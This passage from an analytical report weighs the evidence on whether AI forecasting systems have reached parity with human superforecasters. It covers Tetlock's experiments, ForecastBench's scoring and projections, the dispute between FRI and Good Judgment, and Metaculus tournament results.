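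The bad assistant helped even with the exclusion. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so almost any rough figure helps. A superforecaster would look up the latest figure before starting and would probably gain less.

The experiment provides little information on whether weaker forecasters gained more. The authors expected them to, as several studies of office work had found, but saw almost no difference between the top and bottom halves. They had ranked people using only three short questions, such as whether US gas prices would exceed $4, and guesses about other participants' answers. In the control group, the higher-ranked half was not significantly more accurate on the main questions, so the ranking barely separated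 good forecasters from bad ones and can't show which group benefited more from help. The authors acknowledge that the ranking could not identify consistently excellent forecasters.

The assistants' effect on the combined forecast was also unclear. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the group median was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant had improved the average individual's accuracy but worsened the group's, presumably because it pushed many people in the same direction. With the Bitcoin question included, the bad assistant's group had the best median. The paper reaches no firm conclusion, but a team of superforecasters who all consult the same model would have reason to worry about shared errors.

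The control group also had a chatbot, though a weaker one, so the study measured gains over that chatbot and not over working without AI. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that an assistant could in principle make people's forecasts worse than having none, though they think this unlikely. They also did not compare people who had an assistant with the assistant forecasting alone, so the study cannot show that people improved on the assistant's own forecasts.

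Tetlock and his co-authors did not assume that such partnerships would last. They pointed out that in chess, humans were stronger than computers until 1994, could still improve a human-computer team for about ten years, and then fell far behind. If forecasting follows the same course, they wrote, the human contribution will be "a temporary phenomenon". This was a different use of chess from that in Tetlock's 2015 book, which took the game as a model for partnership.

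### Better instructions made little difference

The third paper, which came out in June 2025, used newer models and had a narrower aim. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested whether better instructions alone could make LLMs more accurate. They tried 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability. Others told the model to reason step by step, start from a base rate, imagine a debate or act as a superforecaster, and one offered it a tip.

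In the main analysis, none of the 37 alternative prompts significantly beat the control. The best, which asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, improved the Brier score by 0.014. Asking for a base rate first improved it by 0.011. These two prompts and one other significantly beat the control in a simpler test that ignored differences between questions and models. Telling the model to be a superforecaster changed the score by 0.001, so the same instruction in the twelve-model study's prompt probably had little effect.

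Two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. Instructing the model to generate several answers and choose the best raised the score by 0.033, and instructing it to start with a prior probability and update it on the evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes, raised it by 0.030. The researchers suspect that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing the calculation. Metaculus later found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did badly in its own small tests.

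A second round combined the most promising prompts, added others from AI companies and earlier research, and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly improved accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts they combined because those had done well on the same 100 questions. The only significant effect in the main analysis came from a prompt that superforecasters had written, which made the models less accurate by 0.023.

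This experiment showed that rewording the prompt was unlikely to close the gap between models and superforecasters, but it had no human participants, so it could not measure that gap. Tetlock and his coauthors wrote that frontier models still trailed the combined forecasts of experienced forecasters on ForecastBench. They expected larger gains from methods such as better information retrieval or further training, neither of which they tested.

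### What the evidence supported in early 2025

When Tetlock gave his Wharton interview in January 2025, the first two papers, the critique and the first ForecastBench results were all available. They were enough to support the view that a good LLM system could forecast about as well as an ordinary tournament crowd, or slightly worse. FutureSearch was more skeptical. It was fairly confident that AI could beat average or even experienced individuals, but thought it very unlikely that any system was close to the crowd or to a top 2 percent Metaculus forecaster.

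Neither side had evidence that AI forecasters matched superforecasters, so Tetlock's reservation about superforecasters in the interview was accurate. But a tie on 31 questions was far too little evidence for him to call the result a "paradigm shift".

His experiments gave almost no indication of how soon the gap might close. The twelve models dated from 2023 and were already old when the journal published the paper. Each experiment also used different questions, and one used a different measure of error, so nobody could infer a trend from the results. To estimate when the gap would close, researchers had to score successive models against the same human standard.

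## ForecastBench and the forecast of parity in 2026

ForecastBench provides a fixed human standard. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock wrote with six others, describes the design. Every two weeks, an automated system draws a new set of questions about future events, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts. Nobody knows the answers yet, so no model can have memorized them.

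Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from public data series. One template is for questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent by a given date, with dates ranging from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A forecaster's overall score is the simple average of their scores on the two types of question.

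### The first human comparison

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave people 200 questions chosen at random from the set the models answered. Five hundred members of the public answered 20 each in an hour. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days, and began by forecasting 20 questions each on their own. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer further questions. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and eight did on average. The best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

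| Brier score (lower is better) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Both sides answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare them question by question, and hard questions affected both equally. Claude did worst on market questions, even though its prompt included the platform's current forecast, and it would have done better by repeating that forecast. The best model without access to those forecasts scored 0.136 overall. Giving models recent news articles did not help.

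The paper also contains an early attempt to predict parity. Models trained with more computing power tended to forecast better, and the trend reached the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But the 95 percent interval ran from about 10²⁶ to nearly 10²⁹, too wide to suggest a date.

### How the difficulty adjustment works

FRI has not published another superforecaster round since, so newer models have answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters. FRI adjusts for question difficulty to compare them, but the adjustment works differently for the two question types.

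For dataset questions, a statistical model treats each squared error as the sum of a forecaster's skill, a question's difficulty and noise. AI models that answered both old and new questions make it possible to compare forecasters across the two sets. If an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.04 in 2024, and a new model beats that older model by 0.02 on this year's questions, the method puts the new model 0.02 behind the superforecasters. Each comparison adds error, and the older model may do worse on recent questions because its knowledge is out of date. FRI therefore stops using AI models for this purpose a year after their training data ends.

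For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the squared error of the market's forecast on the day forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis, Dominus (2026) calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score on the 57 resolved market questions from 2024 as −0.0173, which is their Brier score of 0.0830 minus the market's 0.1003. Anyone who submitted the market's forecast from the due date would score zero. FRI then adds a constant, the market's average error across all questions, to put the result on a familiar scale.

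Dominus reports that in FRI's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. Adjusting for difficulty is clearly better than ignoring it, but it is a weaker basis for comparison than the shared questions used in 2024.

### Projecting a date

As of October 2025, GPT-4.5's score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081, where lower scores are better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, closing the 0.020 gap would take 15 months, which puts parity in May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. FRI instead fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores over time, which put parity in November 2026. The dates differ because a fitted line need not pass through the latest point. If FRI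 dated the models by their release, its line stood at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend.

The 95 percent interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028. Cowen was quoting this update when he passed on the guess of "sometime in 2026". The interval covers only uncertainty about where the line lies. FRI's Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds later pointed out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that it leaves out the possibility that progress does not follow a line.

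In a straight-line projection, AI scores improve by the same amount every year. That pace cannot continue indefinitely, because GPT-4.5's successors would reach a perfect score in about six years, and some events are unpredictable. FRI warned that the last gains might be the hardest. It also noted that superforecasters might improve, partly by using LLMs, whereas the projection keeps their score at its 2024 level.

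The line is also valid only if the scores measure forecasting skill throughout, which was doubtful for market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions they were identical. FRI found that models without access to those forecasts were improving faster, by 0.036 a year, though from a much lower level.

FRI also projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates fall before the overall date because different models led on the two types of question, and overall parity requires a single model to do well on both.

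In January 2026, after FRI had opened the benchmark to outside teams, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017. Elon Musk's company xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI shared second place behind the superforecasters. The trend line again projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

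By March the projected date had slipped to March 2027, although the gap was still 0.017. Kučinskas and colleagues also introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. A line fitted to the same data on this index gave May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The estimate moved by two months when the scale changed and by four when a few new scores arrived, so it supports "late 2026 or 2027" better than any particular year.

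Superforecasters expected to stay ahead for longer. In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Respondents were predicting when AI would beat the benchmark, so a tie in 2026 would not prove them wrong. Good Judgment objected to FRI's description of the superforecasters as "bullish", because many respondents doubted that an AI win would mean much. One respondent thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

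### Likely parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute announced on July 16, 2026, that several AI systems had likely reached parity with the superforecaster median. The strongest system, from Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from that median in accuracy (p = 0.41), nor did entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

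The leading systems do more than put a question to a chatbot. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The version FRI described in January also compared its answer with the market's and reconsidered it if the two were far apart. That step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01. The simpler xAI entry gave Grok search tools and averaged eight forecasts.

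According to FRI, AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. Such early rankings can be unreliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March and only one still did in April. But a lead held by 17 entries from several companies is less likely to be due to chance, even if their errors are related.

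The result on market questions was more surprising, since these more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, and it was the first AI that FRI had named as doing so. Dominus calculated the system's adjusted score as −0.0220 and the superforecasters' as −0.0173. The published intervals imply that this difference of about 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012, so it is almost no evidence of which side is better.

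The change since spring is hard to see from the leaderboard scores. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. Most of the superforecasters' apparent decline came from the constant that FRI adds, which had risen as the pool of questions became harder. Their adjusted score had not moved. The AI forecasts did improve, from a best score in April slightly worse than the market's own forecasts would have earned to one from Cassi that was clearly better. That gain in four months would have taken more than a year at the old pace, so Cassi's score may partly reflect luck.

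Overall, superforecasters and the best specialized AI remained almost level. Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the AI in an October article. The gap in Brier score is about 0.0006, down from 0.020 a year earlier.

### The dispute with Good Judgment

Good Judgment replied to the July announcement eight days later. It objected mainly that FRI compares constantly improving machines with "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". FRI had conceded in its announcement that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

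Good Judgment's account of the human exercise is less accurate. It says the superforecasters worked "largely alone", and in April it said they did not work in teams, but Karger and colleagues describe a group stage that took up roughly half of the nine days. Good Judgment is still right that the exercise differed from its usual practice, because its standing teams don't work by discussing 200 questions over a few days. The company says it normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the average in the study, and lets them update as news arrives. More people and later information would probably have produced a better score. But updating would also have helped the AI forecasters, which also submit a single forecast for each date.

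The lack of shared questions is a more serious problem. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes FRI confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters have no questions in common. FRI relies on the difficulty adjustment to compare them. That adjustment could be unfair if, for example, forecasters find it easier to beat the market on some kinds of question than on others. Dominus checked this and found that correcting for the mix of market questions the superforecasters received changed their score by only 0.0006, in their favor.

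The small number of questions matters more. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count for as much in total as their 521 dataset forecasts, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast. A few unusual outcomes in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have changed the superforecasters' score by more than the remaining gap between them and AI, and new AI entries will not reduce that uncertainty.

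Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems are copying market forecasts "with extra steps". Copying does explain much of ordinary models' performance. Without market forecasts, FRI's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. With them they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the market forecast given in the prompt. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market forecast. This supports the suspicion, raised earlier about Tetlock's base-rate argument, that much of LLMs' accuracy comes from people, although these test models also lacked access to news.

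Copying the market cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because using the newer market forecast on the due date would have earned only 72.3. The superforecasters had the market's numbers too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Both therefore started from the same human judgment and apparently added something to it. The evidence that Cassi added anything is inconclusive. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argues that Cassi should get a separate, uncorrected test because FRI had already singled it out, and it passes that test (p = 0.004). But FRI singled it out for its high score on much of the same data, so some correction for luck is still needed.

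Good Judgment's last complaint is about the subject matter of the questions. It cites market questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, where much of the relevant information is in a sports database. Half of the market questions had a market forecast within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so they were nearly settled. Parity on such a set is only modest evidence of parity on the sparse-data political questions Tetlock had in mind in 2019. The benchmark also leaves out questions with more than two possible answers, which Good Judgment says make up most of its client work.

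FRI promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Harford wrote that FRI was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at FRI, was still citing the July announcement on November 19. A new round would solve the problem of the old baseline. If the leading AI systems answer the same questions, it would also remove the need for the adjustment. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 format only to "reset the clock".

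### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the difficulty adjustment by giving its Pros and the bots the same questions. Its Pro team's lead over a team of the ten best bots reached 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 29. In the next comparison, in spring 2026, the lead was 1.25 points, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4.9 to a bot lead of 2.4. The intervals do not overlap, so the bots had gained on the Pros. According to Wilson, the further change to 0.26 points in the summer (p = 0.935) was too small to distinguish from chance.

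The result depends heavily on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points in the summer, about as badly as the ten-bot team had lost in 2024. In the individual rankings, Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

These results support FRI's finding because they come from a different method and show a gap closing at around the same time. However, Metaculus Pros are a different group from FRI's superforecasters. Hatch insists on the distinction, partly because Good Judgment owns the "Superforecaster" trademark, but also because its forecasters qualify through a separate process and work in teams. No published comparison shows which group is better, so a tie between AI and one group does not establish a tie with the other.

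The Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which the AI only matched the market, did include superforecasters on the same questions. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they held at 100 percent for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year and the test began with the November 2024 decision, so it covers little more than a dozen. On the September question, a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.006 Brier points better than a forecast of 92 percent.

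AI systems have had their clearest win in the Metaculus Cup. They took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won, Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In the spring, the best AI had come third. It was entered by Preseen, a company that de Neufville works with. He wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. Even so, he called the tournament performances "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

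That seems right. People enter the Cup in their spare time, and in the summer of 2025 only 51 of 551 participants forecast more than three quarters of the questions. A bot can easily answer all of them and revise its forecasts every day. The result shows that the best AI systems can outperform hundreds of volunteers under tournament conditions, but not that they would beat a paid team of superforecasters. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest, with the same questions, starting time and access to information for both sides. None had accepted when he wrote in the summer of 2026.
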